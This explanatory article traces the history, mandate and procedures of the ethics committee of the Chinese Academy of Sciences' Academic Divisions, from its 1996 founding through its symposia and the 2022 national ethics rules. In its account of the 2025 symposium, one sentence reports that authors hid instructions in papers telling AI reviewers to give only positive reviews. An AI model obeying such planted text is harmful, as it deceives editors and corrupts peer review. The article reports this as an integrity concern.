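# The science and technology ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Academic Divisions: founding and mandate

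## What the Academic Divisions are, and which body the name refers to

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) employs researchers in the institutes, universities and companies it runs, and is also a society of distinguished scientists who elect new members. Many countries give these two roles to separate organisations. The society's members form the Academic Divisions (学部, or CASAD in English), which the Chinese state treats as its highest advisory body on science and technology. Members need not work for CAS. For example, Hu Haiyan, who chairs the Divisions' committee for ethics work, is a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology.

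The Chinese name of that committee is 科学道德建设委员会, literally the committee for building scientific morality, and "Science Morality Committee" is a fair short translation. It dates from a decision of November 1996. English-language pages also mention a CAS "Science and Technology Ethics Committee" and a CAS "Science and Ethics Committee", but neither appears to be a committee of the Divisions. The distinction is easy to miss because the Divisions once ran the institutes, though they no longer do, and because English tends to translate different Chinese terms as "ethics".

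### From running institutes to advising the state

In *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献*, an essay for the Divisions' seventieth anniversary, the historian Wang Yangzong (2025) traces the idea for them to July 1953. CAS was growing fast, and its Party secretary, Zhang Jiafu, proposed four divisions to involve leading scientists in directing its academic work. The Party group's report to Mao Zedong cited Soviet experience. Wang thinks this was mainly the most acceptable justification at the time, since the planners had also studied academies and national research bodies in Europe, America and Japan.

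Choosing the members took about a year. For the three divisions covering natural science and technology, CAS wrote to 645 experts and received 527 replies proposing 665 names. Ministries, provinces and the Party's Political Bureau then revised the list. The State Council approved 233 members on 31 May 1955, and the Divisions held their founding assembly the next day.

These first members had real authority over research. Under provisional rules of 28 June 1955, each division guided the plans of the institutes in its field and inspected their work. Until 1966 the divisions also decided who in those institutes could be promoted to associate researcher or above, and who could supervise graduate students. Political upheaval then stopped their activity for more than ten years, until they resumed in 1979. In 1981 they briefly held more formal power than ever, when a trial statute made the assembly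 of members the highest decision-making body of the whole academy. The assembly elected a Presidium of 29, and the Presidium chose the president of CAS.

That arrangement lasted little more than two years. At the January 1984 assembly, Fang Yi announced on behalf of the central leadership that the assembly would no longer be the academy's highest decision-making body and would instead become the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. The divisions completed a large review that had covered about half of all CAS institutes by the end of 1986, but then conducted no such reviews for years. In 1987 CAS abolished the divisions' separate offices. In 1993–94 the title "division members" (学部委员) became 院士, which English texts translate as "academicians" or "CAS members".

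Wang writes that by the end of the century the Divisions had become a special structure with no direct ties to the academy's headquarters or its institutes, and calls this a kind of institutional waste. This matters for ethics because a committee of the Divisions could have intervened in an institute's research plan in 1956, but one created in 1996 could not do so merely by belonging to the Divisions. Any power it has over a laboratory must come from some other rule.

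### How the members organise themselves

Membership is the highest academic title in science and technology that the state confers. On the Divisions' Chinese website, the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes it as an honour for life, with elections every two years. More than 1,600 people have held it since 1955.

The members act together in a general assembly. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *General Assembly* page (2024), its functions include electing members of the Presidium, amending the statute and deciding how the individual divisions are organised. According to the academy's Chinese-language account, the assembly has met on a two-year cycle, in even years, since 1994. The cycle has evidently slipped at some point, because the 2026 assembly was the twenty-second, and counting every two years from the seventh in 1994 would make it the twenty-third.

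Between assemblies the Presidium (学部主席团) acts for the members and sets up their committees. It decided in 1996 to create the Science Morality Committee. Its executive chair, Hou Jianguo, is also president of CAS, so the academy of members and the employer of researchers are linked at the top, despite the lack of ties lower down. A bureau of the academy, the 学部工作局, handles day-to-day business. Its staff serve the Presidium, the standing committees of each division and the special committees, which work across all the divisions. They organise elections and advisory studies and handle work on "scientific morality".

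### Ethics, integrity and "scientific morality"

Science and technology ethics (科技伦理) means the values and norms of conduct that research and technological development ought to follow. The CAS Party group (2022), the Communist Party's leadership body inside the academy, gives this definition in its rules on ethics governance, and Hu Haiyan repeated it almost word for word in 2025. The Party group's examples of sensitive work include research that touches on informed consent, privacy or human dignity, and research with human embryos, laboratory animals or dangerous microbes.

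Research integrity (科研诚信) is honesty in doing and reporting research; fabricating data or plagiarising violates it. Scientific morality (科学道德) is the wider standard of personal and professional conduct expected of a scientist, including honesty.

Researchers can breach ethics without breaching integrity, for example by experimenting on embryos without approval and then reporting the results truthfully. Chinese administrators know the difference but often handle the two together. The academy's committee on research misconduct, the CAS Research Morality Committee, issued *关于在生物医学研究中恪守科研伦理的诚信提醒* (2019), an "integrity reminder" about observing research ethics in biomedical research. The notice's opening sentence describes integrity as the cornerstone of innovation, morality as the researcher's basic code of conduct, and ethics as a social responsibility of scientists. In 2022 the Party group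 went further and classed violations of ethical norms as a form of research misconduct, to be investigated under the same procedure as other misconduct.

The distinctions are mostly lost in English because translators use "ethics" for both 道德 (morality) and 伦理 (ethics). The Chinese Academy of Sciences' short news item *2024 Science and Technology International Ethics Symposium Held in Shanghai* (2024) uses the word in both senses. The Divisions' "Science Ethics Construction Committee", where "ethics" translates 道德, hosted the symposium, which was about ethics in the sense of 伦理.

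The wording of the members' statute varies in a different way. Sun Zifa (2014), in *两院修章程立新规 让院士之"钢"用于创新之"刃"*, quoted the Chinese rule that the Divisions should urge a member to give up the title after a serious violation of 科学道德, together with grave misconduct and harm to the Divisions' reputation. Two years later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Urges Academicians to Observe Laws, Ethics* (2016) described what looks like the same rule as one about "professional and social ethics". A revision may have changed the Chinese wording in between. Either way, an English reader would not guess that "professional and social ethics" is connected with the word in the committee's name.

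The English name "Science Ethics Construction Committee" can mislead. It suggests a body for 科技伦理 (science and technology ethics), which is part of the committee's work. The Chinese name does not contain that term, so a Chinese reader looking for an ethics committee by name would miss it.

### Which committee does the ethics work

The most direct evidence comes from Hu Haiyan, who chairs the Science Morality Committee. In *胡海岩：加强科技伦理治理 遴选培养优秀人才*, published in the anniversary issue of the academy's journal, the editorial board of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2025) asked Hu what part the committee should play in the governance of science and technology ethics. Hu answered that it carries out the ethics research, commissions several projects a year and holds an annual symposium. The exchange is also good evidence that the Divisions have no second committee devoted to ethics,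 since that committee's chair would have been the obvious person to ask, and Hu would have had every opportunity to mention it.

The rest of the issue is consistent with this. Its editors interviewed the chairs of four committees of the Divisions: the Consultation and Evaluation Committee, which handles advisory studies for the government; the Science Morality Committee; a committee for academic activities and publishing; and one for science popularisation and education. None has 科技伦理 in its name. The editors did not say that these were the only committees, so the list alone does not show which body the name refers to. But Wang, in the same issue, also credits the Science Morality Committee with holding the ethics symposia since 2011 and with long-term support for ethics research.

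The Divisions' English website describes the same arrangement in vaguer terms. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Enforcement of Scientific Ethics* page lists the promotion of integrity, codes of conduct for members, investigations of members and research on science and technology ethics under one heading, and mentions no separate ethics committee.

The Party group's 2022 rules cover the whole academy in a single text, so they had to distinguish between its committees. They refer to an academy-wide Science and Technology Ethics Committee (院科技伦理委员会), which oversees ethics in the units CAS runs, and to an academy-wide Research Morality Committee. The committee they name for the Divisions is the Science Morality Committee, which receives complaints that a member has violated ethical norms. If the Divisions had had a dedicated ethics committee in October 2022, it would surely have had some role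 in these rules.

Searches under the most likely names for such a body (学部科技伦理委员会, 学部科技伦理研究委员会 and 学部科学技术伦理工作委员会) turn up no charter or founding notice. CAS could still have an internal working group that it has never announced, but a standing committee with a public role and its own name is very unlikely.

This could have changed in July 2026, when the members held their twenty-second general assembly. On 8 July, Hu Minqi (2026), in *科学家精神领航，让科技向善而行*, still described organising ethics research as an important duty of the Science Morality Committee and Hu Haiyan as its chair. Coverage collected on the news site 科学网's page about the assembly, *中国科学院第二十二次院士大会* (2026), likewise refers to the publishing and popularisation committees as working bodies. The plenary session followed on 9 July, with 573 members present. Ke Xun (2026), in *中国科学院召开第二十二次院士大会全体会议*, reported that the special committees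 gave their reports and that the assembly elected the members' representatives to the tenth Presidium. Ke did not mention a new committee or a merger.

The article that names Hu Haiyan as chair appeared the day before the election, and a new Presidium can rearrange its committees. CAS does not seem to have published a list of committees under the tenth Presidium. The Science Morality Committee was therefore the responsible body up to July 2026 and probably still is, though its chair and membership may have changed.

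### The "Science and Ethics Committee" with a general assembly

A page on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' main English website seems to contradict all this. It describes a "General Assembly of Science and Ethics Committee", which meets every two years, usually in the last week of June in an even-numbered year. The academy calls this assembly "the highest organizational form of the ethics in science and technology" of CAS. Taken literally, this would make the committee a large standing institution with its own supreme assembly.

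The sentence is odd because an assembly can be the highest form of an organisation but hardly of ethics. The academy's *General Assembly* page uses the same phrase, "highest organizational form", for the assembly of CAS members in relation to the Academic Divisions, and gives the same two-year interval. The Chinese account of the members' assembly also specifies even-numbered years of the Gregorian calendar, as does the English sentence about the ethics committee. The most likely explanation is that someone adapted a description of the members' assembly and replaced the names.

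The last week of June fits less well, since the 2014 members' assembly had ended by 13 June and the 2026 plenary session took place on 9 July. The phrase may come from an older description of the members' timetable, or the ethics committee may once have planned meetings for that week. Nothing on the page shows which is right, since it gives no members, charter, founding date or record of an assembly that met. Most of the page consists of short comments by three scholars, two of them from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a separate institution. One comment, from March 2023, is about calls to pause the development of ChatGPT.

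BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists the posts of the AI researcher Zeng Yi, which help identify the committee the page is about. Two entries, both dated from 2021, are for chair of a committee on information technology and artificial intelligence, one under the "Science and Ethics Committee" of CAS and the other under the "Science and Technology Ethics Committee" of CAS. These are almost certainly the same post translated two ways. If so, "Science and Ethics Committee" is another English name for the academy-wide 院科技伦理委员会, which would also explain why the page is on the academy's general website and not on the Divisions' own. Nothing on the page can be used to date or describe a committee of the Divisions.

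A newer body with a similar name makes confusion more likely. The China Science and Technology Ethics Society (中国科技伦理学会) held its founding meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026 (Gao Yali, 2026, *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长*). Its first president, Mei Hong, is a CAS member, but the society belongs to neither CAS nor the Divisions. It is a national scholarly association under the China Association for Science and Technology, with its secretariat at Fudan.

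## Why and when the Divisions made ethics a standing task

The Divisions' ethics work began in stages. In November 1996, the Presidium decided to create the Science Morality Committee, seemingly mainly to address how CAS members behave. The committee has held a yearly symposium on science and technology ethics since 2011, and it had probably begun funding ethics research by 2017. The symposium and research deal mainly with what new technology may do to people and society, which became part of the committee's regular work much later than members' conduct.

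### 1996: the conduct of members

The committee was founded in 1996. Wang Yangzong gives that year in the anniversary essay of 2025, and Xinhua's *Top scientist lambastes scientific misconduct* (2006) had already reported that CAS and the separate Chinese Academy of Engineering each set up an ethics committee that year. Only Wang gives the month, November, but Wang directs the academy's centre for research on its own history and works from its archives. The day may have been 6 November, when the Presidium met to revise the rules for electing members. That date appears in the list of revisions at the head of the rules, *中国科学院院士增选工作实施细则* (2000), but the list does not mention the committee, so the Presidium could have created it at another meeting that month.

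CAS later set up a "central scientific ethics committee" and committees in nearly all of its institutes, the news site SciDev.Net reported in *New ethics guidelines for China’s researchers*. These committees investigate misconduct in the institutes, and when they were set up has no bearing on when the Divisions' committee was founded.

The Presidium's reasons are harder to establish, because it does not seem to have published any at the time. There is evidence of what worried Chinese scientists in the years before, and officials gave explanations afterwards.

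Scientists had been publicly arguing about research conduct since 1981. That year the biochemist Zou Chenglu and three other division members wrote to a science newspaper proposing a discussion of standards in research. The discussion ran for a year. Zhang Cunhao (2002), in *加强科学道德建设，促进科学事业发展*, calls it the first time since 1949 that the scientific community had voluntarily examined itself. Zhang, a CAS member, headed the supervision committee of the National Natural Science Foundation, one of the main funders of basic research in China.

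Zhang also describes the case that revived the debate in 1993. A lecturer who applied to the foundation for a grant listed 25 papers supposedly published abroad, of which at least 23 were false. Of these, 21 either did not exist or were not by the lecturer, and the other two copied foreign authors word for word. The foundation cancelled the lecturer's grant and barred further applications indefinitely. In November 1994 it invited several hundred young grant holders to hear talks on research morality. Zou spoke there, and the foundation's journal printed the talk as *中国科学的前途寄托在你们身上* (1995). Zou's daughter, Zou Zongping, says in the memoir *追求真理、讲真话的邹承鲁* (2023) that Zou later wrote more than fifty articles as part of a campaign against academic corruption.

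Officials later blamed the market economy for misconduct in science. When CAS adopted a code of conduct for members in 2001, Scott (2001) reported the view of *People's Daily* that science, like the rest of Chinese society, had suffered from occasional "neglect of morality and even moral degradation" as markets developed. Lu Yongxiang, then president of CAS, told Xinhua in 2006 that misconduct had become more frequent after the market reforms, and also blamed the way public research money was distributed. According to Zhang, some people exploited gaps in the law while the market system was new, and low success rates made the competition for grants fierce.

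These explanations fit the 1993 case, but they all date from at least five years after the Presidium's 1996 decision. They are good evidence of how senior scientists understood the problem by 2001, but only indirect evidence of why the Presidium acted.

They also do not explain why CAS members needed a committee. Zhang writes that most of the offenders the foundation had caught were young researchers, and does not identify any of them as a member. CAS probably wanted its members to set an example, as Lu asked them to do when the 2001 code came out. Their influence is another likely reason. Wang Yangzong writes that members had little formal power but considerable hidden power, because institutions kept inviting them onto panels that chose projects and awarded prizes, and that the public came to resent the resulting privileges. Wang is describing the turn of the century and does not connect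 this with the committee. Still, the title of "academician" was only two years old in 1996, and the Presidium had an obvious interest in protecting it.

Conduct was still the theme in June 2010, when Chen Yiyu presented the committee's report to the general assembly. According to a summary by People's Daily Online (2010), the committee urged members to be more self-disciplined if they wanted to keep their title.

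### 2011 and 2017: the effects of technology

While it was still drafting the 2001 code, the committee sent a delegation to Britain, France and Germany to learn how academies, ministries and funders there dealt with misconduct. Zhang, who writes as one of the visitors, reported that their hosts understood "scientific morality" to include the ethics of genetics, the environment and information networks as well as honest research.

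The French Academy of Sciences suggested that Chinese scientists take a larger part in international discussions of ethics. One example was landmines, which were still killing and injuring people decades after being buried, a problem more scientists could help to address. Zhang agreed that few Chinese scientists took part, and proposed that the foundation strengthen ethics review for projects in sensitive fields.

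Members were also raising these questions outside the committee. The life scientist Zhu Zuoyan, a CAS member, and several colleagues proposed a conference on ethics in Chinese life science. It was held in Beijing on 17–19 April 2002 as the 180th of the Xiangshan Science Conferences, a series of expert meetings, and about 40 scientists, ethicists, social scientists and lawyers attended. According to Gong Xu's *我国生命科学研究中的伦理与法律问题* (2002), they discussed the social responsibility of scientists and the ethical problems of making law and policy for the field. The conference was not an event of the Divisions, but it shows that concern about technology was well established among members nine years before the committee's first symposium.

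The reason the symposium began in 2011 is unknown. Wang Yangzong gives the year without a reason, and Hu Haiyan did not discuss how the symposium originated in the 2025 interview. A national campaign that began the same year may have prompted it. In September 2011 the China Association for Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education announced that all new graduate students would receive instruction in scientific morality. Experts from CAS helped write the teaching outline, *科学道德与学风建设宣讲参考大纲*.

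The campaign is a weak explanation, though, because it was about integrity and good academic habits. That would have been a reason for more work on conduct, but not for a symposium on science and technology ethics. The first symposium may also have taken place before September. Given what its delegation had heard in Europe, the committee seems more likely to have widened its interests gradually than in response to a single event, but this is a guess.

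The starting year is reasonably secure, although Wang is the only source for it. Hu confirms that the committee holds one symposium a year but does not say when this began. The series was still running in 2025. That year's symposium, held on 26 September, was on research integrity in the age of artificial intelligence (CASAD, *Symposium on Science and Technology Ethics*, 2025), a subject that combines the committee's older and newer concerns.

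The start of the research programme is the least certain of the three dates. The best evidence is a funding note in Wang Huiyuan, Li Pengfei, Xu Lijuan and colleagues (2021), *基因编辑技术伦理治理探讨*, an article on the governance of gene editing. The note credits a science and technology ethics research project of the Divisions, number XBKJLL2017001. The letters match the initials of *xuebu keji lunli* (学部科技伦理, "Academic Divisions, science and technology ethics"). The next four digits are almost certainly the year, and 001 suggests the first project on that year's list. The programme therefore probably existed by 2017. There may well have been earlier projects, since Wang Yangzong describes the committee's support for ethics research as long-term and gives no starting year.

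### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose genes he had altered to make them immune to HIV. Hundreds of Chinese scientists condemned the experiment (Wang Xiaodong, 2019, *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*). Much of China's present system of ethics governance came after this case, though the Divisions' ethics work may have begun earlier.

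The committee and its ethics symposia began too early to be a response to He Jiankui's experiment. By November 2018, when people outside his circle could first have reacted to it, the committee was twenty-two years old and had been holding symposia since 2011. The research programme also seems to have begun before then, but it is the only part whose date depends on an interpretation of a project number.

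Chinese scientists had also worried about gene editing before 2018. In 2015 researchers first used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places, on human embryos. Wang Huiyuan and colleagues recount that scientists at an international summit then agreed to allow basic research on embryos but called clinical use irresponsible. In June 2016 another Xiangshan conference recommended prompt work on regulation and ethics. It also recommended banning clinical trials and applications of the kinds of editing most likely to cause serious ethical and social problems.

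Since 2003, the Chinese government's principles on stem-cell research had prohibited implanting human embryos used for research in the reproductive system of a person or an animal. Part of the problem was supervision. Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist who advised the National Health Commission, told Wang Xiaodong that government departments had different regulations and standards, which left loopholes in the oversight of many projects.

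The case made governments and scientific leaders act faster. In December 2018 the Ministry of Education told universities to check their own gene-editing projects. Bai Chunli, then president of CAS, and the heads of two American academies called in *Science* for an international consensus on standards. In May 2019 Zhai and three other Chinese ethicists published an article in *Nature* asking for clearer rules and severe punishments.

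Scholars also wrote more about the subject. Wang Huiyuan and colleagues found 587 papers on the ethics of gene editing in a worldwide database, 365 of them published since the case. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because the total number of gene-editing papers was growing by more than 20% a year.

The clearest sign of new ethics work by the Divisions is a special issue on ethics governance, which the academy's journal published in November 2021 with guidance from the bureau that serves the Divisions. The editors' note traces the special issue to a 2019 call by the Party's Central Committee to improve the system of ethics governance, and does not mention He Jiankui. His case may have led the Divisions to do more ethics work, but if it influenced the special issue, it probably did so mostly through national policy.

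### The national committee and the 2022 Opinions

The first large change in national policy came on 24 July 2019, when China announced a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission (国家科技伦理委员会). A high-level Party commission on reform had approved the plan. It is unclear when the ethics commission was founded, since the government had released no details a month after the announcement, but it had members, including Zhai, by March 2022. It is a state body that coordinates policy nationwide, and neither CAS nor the Divisions run it.

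He Jiankui's experiment helped bring this about, but the idea was older. Zhai told Wang Xiaodong that there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee, and that China urgently needed one because life science and artificial intelligence were developing rapidly. The experiment seems to have given an existing proposal the political support it had lacked.

The second change was a set of rules for everyone who does research. On 20 March 2022 the state news agency published *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), which the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had issued. The science ministry had released a draft in July 2021. The Opinions were the country's first comprehensive guideline on the subject, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields*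 (2022), a reprinted *China Daily* report. In that report Xiangli Bin, a vice-minister of science and technology, explained that governance could not keep up with the growth of Chinese science. The Opinions do not mention He Jiankui.

They make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies primarily responsible for ethics in their own work. In the English translation, an organisation must set up an ethics review committee if it works in fields such as life science, medicine and artificial intelligence, or if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. A committee must approve any research involving humans or laboratory animals before it begins, and an organisation that cannot form its own committee must use another's. For the riskiest kinds of research, the national commission draws up a list, researchers must register their projects, and outside experts check the committee's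 decision. Organisations must also investigate violations by their own staff. Penalties include loss of funding and a temporary ban on government-funded research.

The Opinions give learned societies the lighter task of encouraging self-discipline among scientists and explaining ethics to the public. They also support creating a China Society for Science and Technology Ethics and promise support for institutions and think tanks that study ethical problems in advance. The Divisions' committee was already doing this kind of work, but the Opinions do not mention CAS or the Divisions and give the committee no new power. CAS had to work out its own arrangements, which its Party group did in October 2022.

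Artificial intelligence appears in three places in the Opinions, each time in a list with life science and medicine: the duty to set up review committees, and the plans to write ethical norms for these fields and to study possible legislation on them between 2021 and 2025. The Opinions have no rules specific to AI, although their general principles on privacy, discrimination and the right to know apply to it. Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at a CAS institute, said in the Chinese Academy of Sciences reprint that AI badly needed a comprehensive system of ethics review, and that personal data and users' right to know and choose were weak points worldwide.

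In 2025, Hu Haiyan called the Opinions a milestone but thought much detailed work remained. Hu said that all medical schools in China taught ethics, but that coverage was patchier in science, engineering and agriculture, and there were too few qualified teachers. As a university teacher, Hu was very worried that graduate students would use the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to write their theses, but said the students saw it as a convenient writing tool.

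## What the committee may do, and how it differs from the advisory committee

The Chinese Academy of Sciences lists the Science Morality Committee's duties as writing and enforcing rules, organising ethics research, and promoting good conduct. Only the first gives the committee power over anyone, and the rules apply only to CAS members.

In its promotional work, the committee mainly encourages integrity among members and produces publications on academic ethics. Since 2017 it has also run a yearly event called 科学人生·百年 (roughly "a life in science, a hundred years"), which, judging by its name, marks centenaries. Wang Yangzong lists the event with a series of members' biographies among the Divisions' efforts to celebrate the spirit of scientists.

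### The rules for members

In November 2001, the Divisions adopted a "self-discipline code on scientific morality" for members (院士科学道德自律准则). Judging by its title, the code relied on members to hold themselves to it. Scott reported that Lu Yongxiang also asked members for self-discipline at the time.

In October 2004 the Divisions began a trial of measures for dealing with members who violate scientific morality (院士违背科学道德行为处理办法). The measures added a procedure for cases in which self-discipline failed. Wang mentions no earlier procedure, so the committee may have worked for eight years without one.

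The 2014 code of conduct (中国科学院院士行为规范) seems to have been broader. Its title refers to members' behaviour in general and no longer to scientific morality, and Wang describes it as a further protection for their collective reputation. The members' statute also changed that June. Under the statute, the Divisions should urge serious offenders to give up the title, and Sun Zifa reported that they would revoke it in the worst cases, or if a member harmed national interests or broke the law. The new statute also gave members the right to renounce the title. The general assembly amends the statute, so the committee does not control these penalties.

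A stricter code replaced the 2014 one in August 2023. *Chinese Academy of Sciences amends regulations for academics* (Jiang, 2023) reports that it has 33 provisions in six chapters, including a new chapter on banned behaviour. The code bars members from publicly expressing academic opinions on subjects outside their own field and limits the events they may attend as "academicians". Sixth Tone's *China’s Top Science Body to Experts* adds that their public statements must be in line with the general policy of the Party's Central Committee. It quotes the explanation in *Beijing Daily* that members had often spoken on unrelated matters, causing public debate and putting respect for the title at risk.

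The Presidium approved the 2023 code. The academy lists writing and revising such codes among the committee's duties, so the committee probably drafts them and the Presidium decides whether to approve them.

The ban on speaking outside one's field could be awkward for an ethics committee, because ethical questions rarely fall within one discipline. Hu Haiyan, the committee's chair, studies the dynamics of aircraft structures but has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence since the ban came in. The ban evidently does not stop members from discussing the ethics of other fields, at least when they speak for the committee.

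### Complaints against members

Section five of the 2022 rules, which the CAS Party group issued, sets out a separate procedure for complaints that a member has violated ethical norms, for example by doing sensitive research without approval. The Science Morality Committee receives the complaint and asks the department or organisation responsible for the member's employment to investigate. If the investigation confirms a violation, the committee deals with it under "relevant regulations", which presumably means the members' code and statute.

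If the member is a professor at Tsinghua University, for instance, the committee would have to ask Tsinghua to investigate. The Chinese verb for this step, 商请, means to make a polite request of a body when neither side can give the other orders. This is a weakness in the arrangement because the committee depends on the employer's findings, and an employer may be reluctant to find fault with one of its most eminent scientists.

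The academy's English list of duties includes "conducting investigations" into members' actions, which suggests a stronger role. The committee may investigate other kinds of misconduct itself, or the English wording may be imprecise. The 2022 rules are more precise about ethics violations and leave the fact-finding to others.

The rules are less clear about a member who also runs a CAS institute. Cases against the heads of CAS units go to the office of the academy-wide Research Morality Committee, while complaints against members go to the Science Morality Committee. Both requirements could be met if the Science Morality Committee took the complaint and asked that office to investigate, but the rules do not specify this.

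### Ethics research and the symposia

Besides commissioning ethics projects, the committee holds symposia. By CASAD's count, the one in September 2025 was the fourteenth since 2011. Annual symposia would have made fifteen, so either the committee missed a year or the count excludes the 2024 international meeting.

The 2019 symposium, held the summer after He Jiankui's announcement, was on how China should respond to problems of science and technology ethics in an international context. Fang Quyun (2019) reported on it for *Guangming Daily* in *科学研究怎样守好伦理之门*. Xu Zhihong, a plant physiologist and CAS member, warned that edits to the human genome are hard to reverse and can pass to later generations. Xu wanted clear penalties and a national authority with legal powers. China announced its plan for a national ethics commission at about the same time. Li Dongfeng, a biologist who had taught for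 more than thirty years, complained that many students had so little respect for life that animal experiments turned the laboratory into a slaughterhouse.

Zhang Zhaoxiang, of the CAS Institute of Automation, explained how an artificial intelligence system can pick up prejudice from the people who label its training data. If the labelers keep connecting women with housework, the system may identify a picture of a man doing housework as a woman cooking. Zhang was also concerned about emotional attachment. As systems learn to suit young people's needs, people may feel more comfortable with robots than with each other, and their social lives may suffer in the long run.

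The committee held its first international symposium in Shanghai on 14 October 2024. Hu said in the 2025 interview that more than ten well-known ethics scholars from abroad had met leading Chinese scholars there and agreed with them on several points about life science, medicine and artificial intelligence. Hu did not specify the points, so it is hard to tell how significant the agreement was. Hu also thought that rules should suit each country's stage of development, and that China should speak for developing countries as well as for itself. CASAD's *2026 International Symposium on Ethics in Science and Technology* (2026) announced a second symposium for November 2026 in Haikou and described the event as held every two years.

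At the 2025 symposium on AI and research integrity, which more than 70 people attended, Hu said that tools for detecting AI-generated text lag behind the tools that produce it, which makes misconduct harder to find. Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, said that generative AI makes fraud easy and its results look well structured. Some authors had hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Tan Tieniu, the Party secretary of Nanjing University, worried about the long-term effects if false content enters the academic literature undetected.

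Hu's remarks about DeepSeek, six months earlier, were less about fraud than about who should decide how researchers use such tools. Developers and users may want different things, and even among users, the academic community may disagree with individual scholars. Hu concluded that these groups must negotiate how the tools are governed, but insisted that ethics must constrain the use of DeepSeek in scientific writing. Hu also wanted universities and institutes to review ethics strictly and consider the results in staff assessments and promotions, though the committee cannot order any of these measures.

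### Whether ethics and integrity belong together

The committee deals with both ethics and integrity, but Chang Zengyi, a professor of life sciences at Peking University, argued at its 2019 symposium that the two should be kept apart. Chang said that ethics rests on consensus, so views change as people come to understand a technology better, while integrity is a matter of professional morality and needs clear rules. If Chang is right, punishing ethical violations in the same way as plagiarism is risky, because the ethical standard may later look mistaken.

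Zhai Xiaomei gave the same meeting an example that supports part of this. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, but Robert Edwards, who helped develop the technique, did not receive a Nobel Prize for it until 2010. According to Zhai, it took decades of experience to settle doubts about safety and win the public over. Zhai treated fundamental moral disagreements as separate from safety.

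In 2022 the Party group took the opposite approach to Chang's and classed ethical violations as research misconduct. Chinese administrators were already doing this when Chang objected to it. The Ministry of Science and Technology had taken a similar approach for its national research programmes in *国家科技计划实施中科研不端行为处理办法（试行）* (2006). From January 2007, breaking the rules on informed consent, privacy or the protection of laboratory animals counted as misconduct in these programmes, alongside plagiarism and invented data. The national trial rules on integrity cases, *科研诚信案件调查处理规则（试行）*, also include violations of research ethics.

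The examples of violations in the 2022 rules make the disagreement smaller than it looks. They are:

- applying for ethics review with false information;
- forging or altering the result of a review;
- doing sensitive research without approval;
- departing from the review committee's decision;
- changing the research plan without a new review;
- concealing information about the review when applying for funding or submitting a paper.

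All of these concern the review process. Whether a researcher obtained approval is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't change if people later decide the committee was too strict. Forging an approval is also dishonest. Chang's objection would be much stronger against a rule that punished researchers for approved work that others considered immoral, but the list includes nothing like that.

Treating the two together is also practical because integrity cases already have investigators and a procedure. The main risk is that the list is only illustrative. The general rule covers any violation of ethical norms, so an investigator could apply it to a norm that is vague or still disputed, which is the situation Chang had in mind.

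AI weakens the other half of Chang's distinction, the assumption that integrity can have clear rules. Mei asked the 2025 symposium whether errors invented by a language model are honest mistakes or the user's responsibility, and whether a model can be an author. Both questions concern integrity, but there is no consensus on either yet. Hu and the graduate students disagree about DeepSeek for the same reason. It would be better to distinguish settled rules from unsettled ones, whichever subject they belong to.

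### The line with the Consultation and Evaluation Committee

CASAD's *Consultation and Evaluation* lists six tasks for the Divisions' advisory committee, the Consultation and Evaluation Committee (咨询评议工作委员会). They include starting its own studies, taking on studies that others request, and advising on regional and local development. None of the six involves members' conduct or ethics.

The structural biologist Rao Zihe chairs this committee. In *饶子和：建设战略人才力量 传承“求真”科学精神*, a 2025 interview with the editorial board of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, Rao said the Presidium founded it in 1995, nine years after the Divisions began their first advisory projects. The Presidium and the committee plan and coordinate the work. The standing committee of each division chooses topics, organises the studies and checks the results, and a CAS think tank, the Institutes of Science and Development,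 helps combine them. By Wang's count, the Divisions have produced nearly 400 reports and recommendations in about ten years. Rao mentioned ethics only in passing, as something to teach young scientists and in a list of scientific values.

The two committees differ most clearly in matters of discipline, where the Consultation and Evaluation Committee has no role. The difference is less clear in research, because a study of an ethical problem often ends with advice to the government. Under the 2022 rules, the yearly ethics symposium should lead to policy advice, and Hu wants the committee's research projects to do the same.

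The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019) summarises the case for a national commission under the State Council, China's cabinet, from a study led by the academy member Lin Qishui. Lin's team found that ethics review in China was often a formality. Foreign researchers running drug trials could look for another Chinese partner if one institution's committee refused approval, and some scientists sought review only when they were about to publish. No organisation supervised the review committees or settled disagreements between them.

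The team proposed a permanent commission with sub-commissions on subjects such as stem cells, synthetic biology and food safety. The commission would advise on policy, promote legislation and write common principles for review committees. The summary still refers to the National Health and Family Planning Commission, which the government dissolved in March 2018, so the team probably did most of the work before He Jiankui's announcement.

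The academy says only that "the Academic Divisions" commissioned the study. The Consultation and Evaluation Committee seems more likely to have done so, because the study recommends a new state body, and institutional advice of this kind is that committee's main business. But the study's subject suggests the Science Morality Committee, which could have commissioned it as an ethics project.

By contrast, the 2021 article on gene editing by Wang Huiyuan and colleagues credits the Divisions' ethics programme in its funding note. It divides the ethical problems into technical, social and ecological ones. For example, editing may change the wrong part of the genome or only some of an embryo's cells, parents may use it to select their children's traits, and the changes may affect later generations unpredictably. The article recommends that government departments coordinate their rules, weigh risks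 and benefits before funding a project, and issue guidelines for medical research that uses gene editing.

These recommendations are policy advice, which the authors offer as a reference for decision-makers. The article also appeared in the 2021 special issue on ethics governance, which the editors say they built around the Divisions' advisory projects (咨询项目). The editors may have used that term loosely to include ethics projects, or they may have added an ethics project to an issue mostly about advisory work. Either way, research paid for by the ethics programme served the same purpose as an advisory study.

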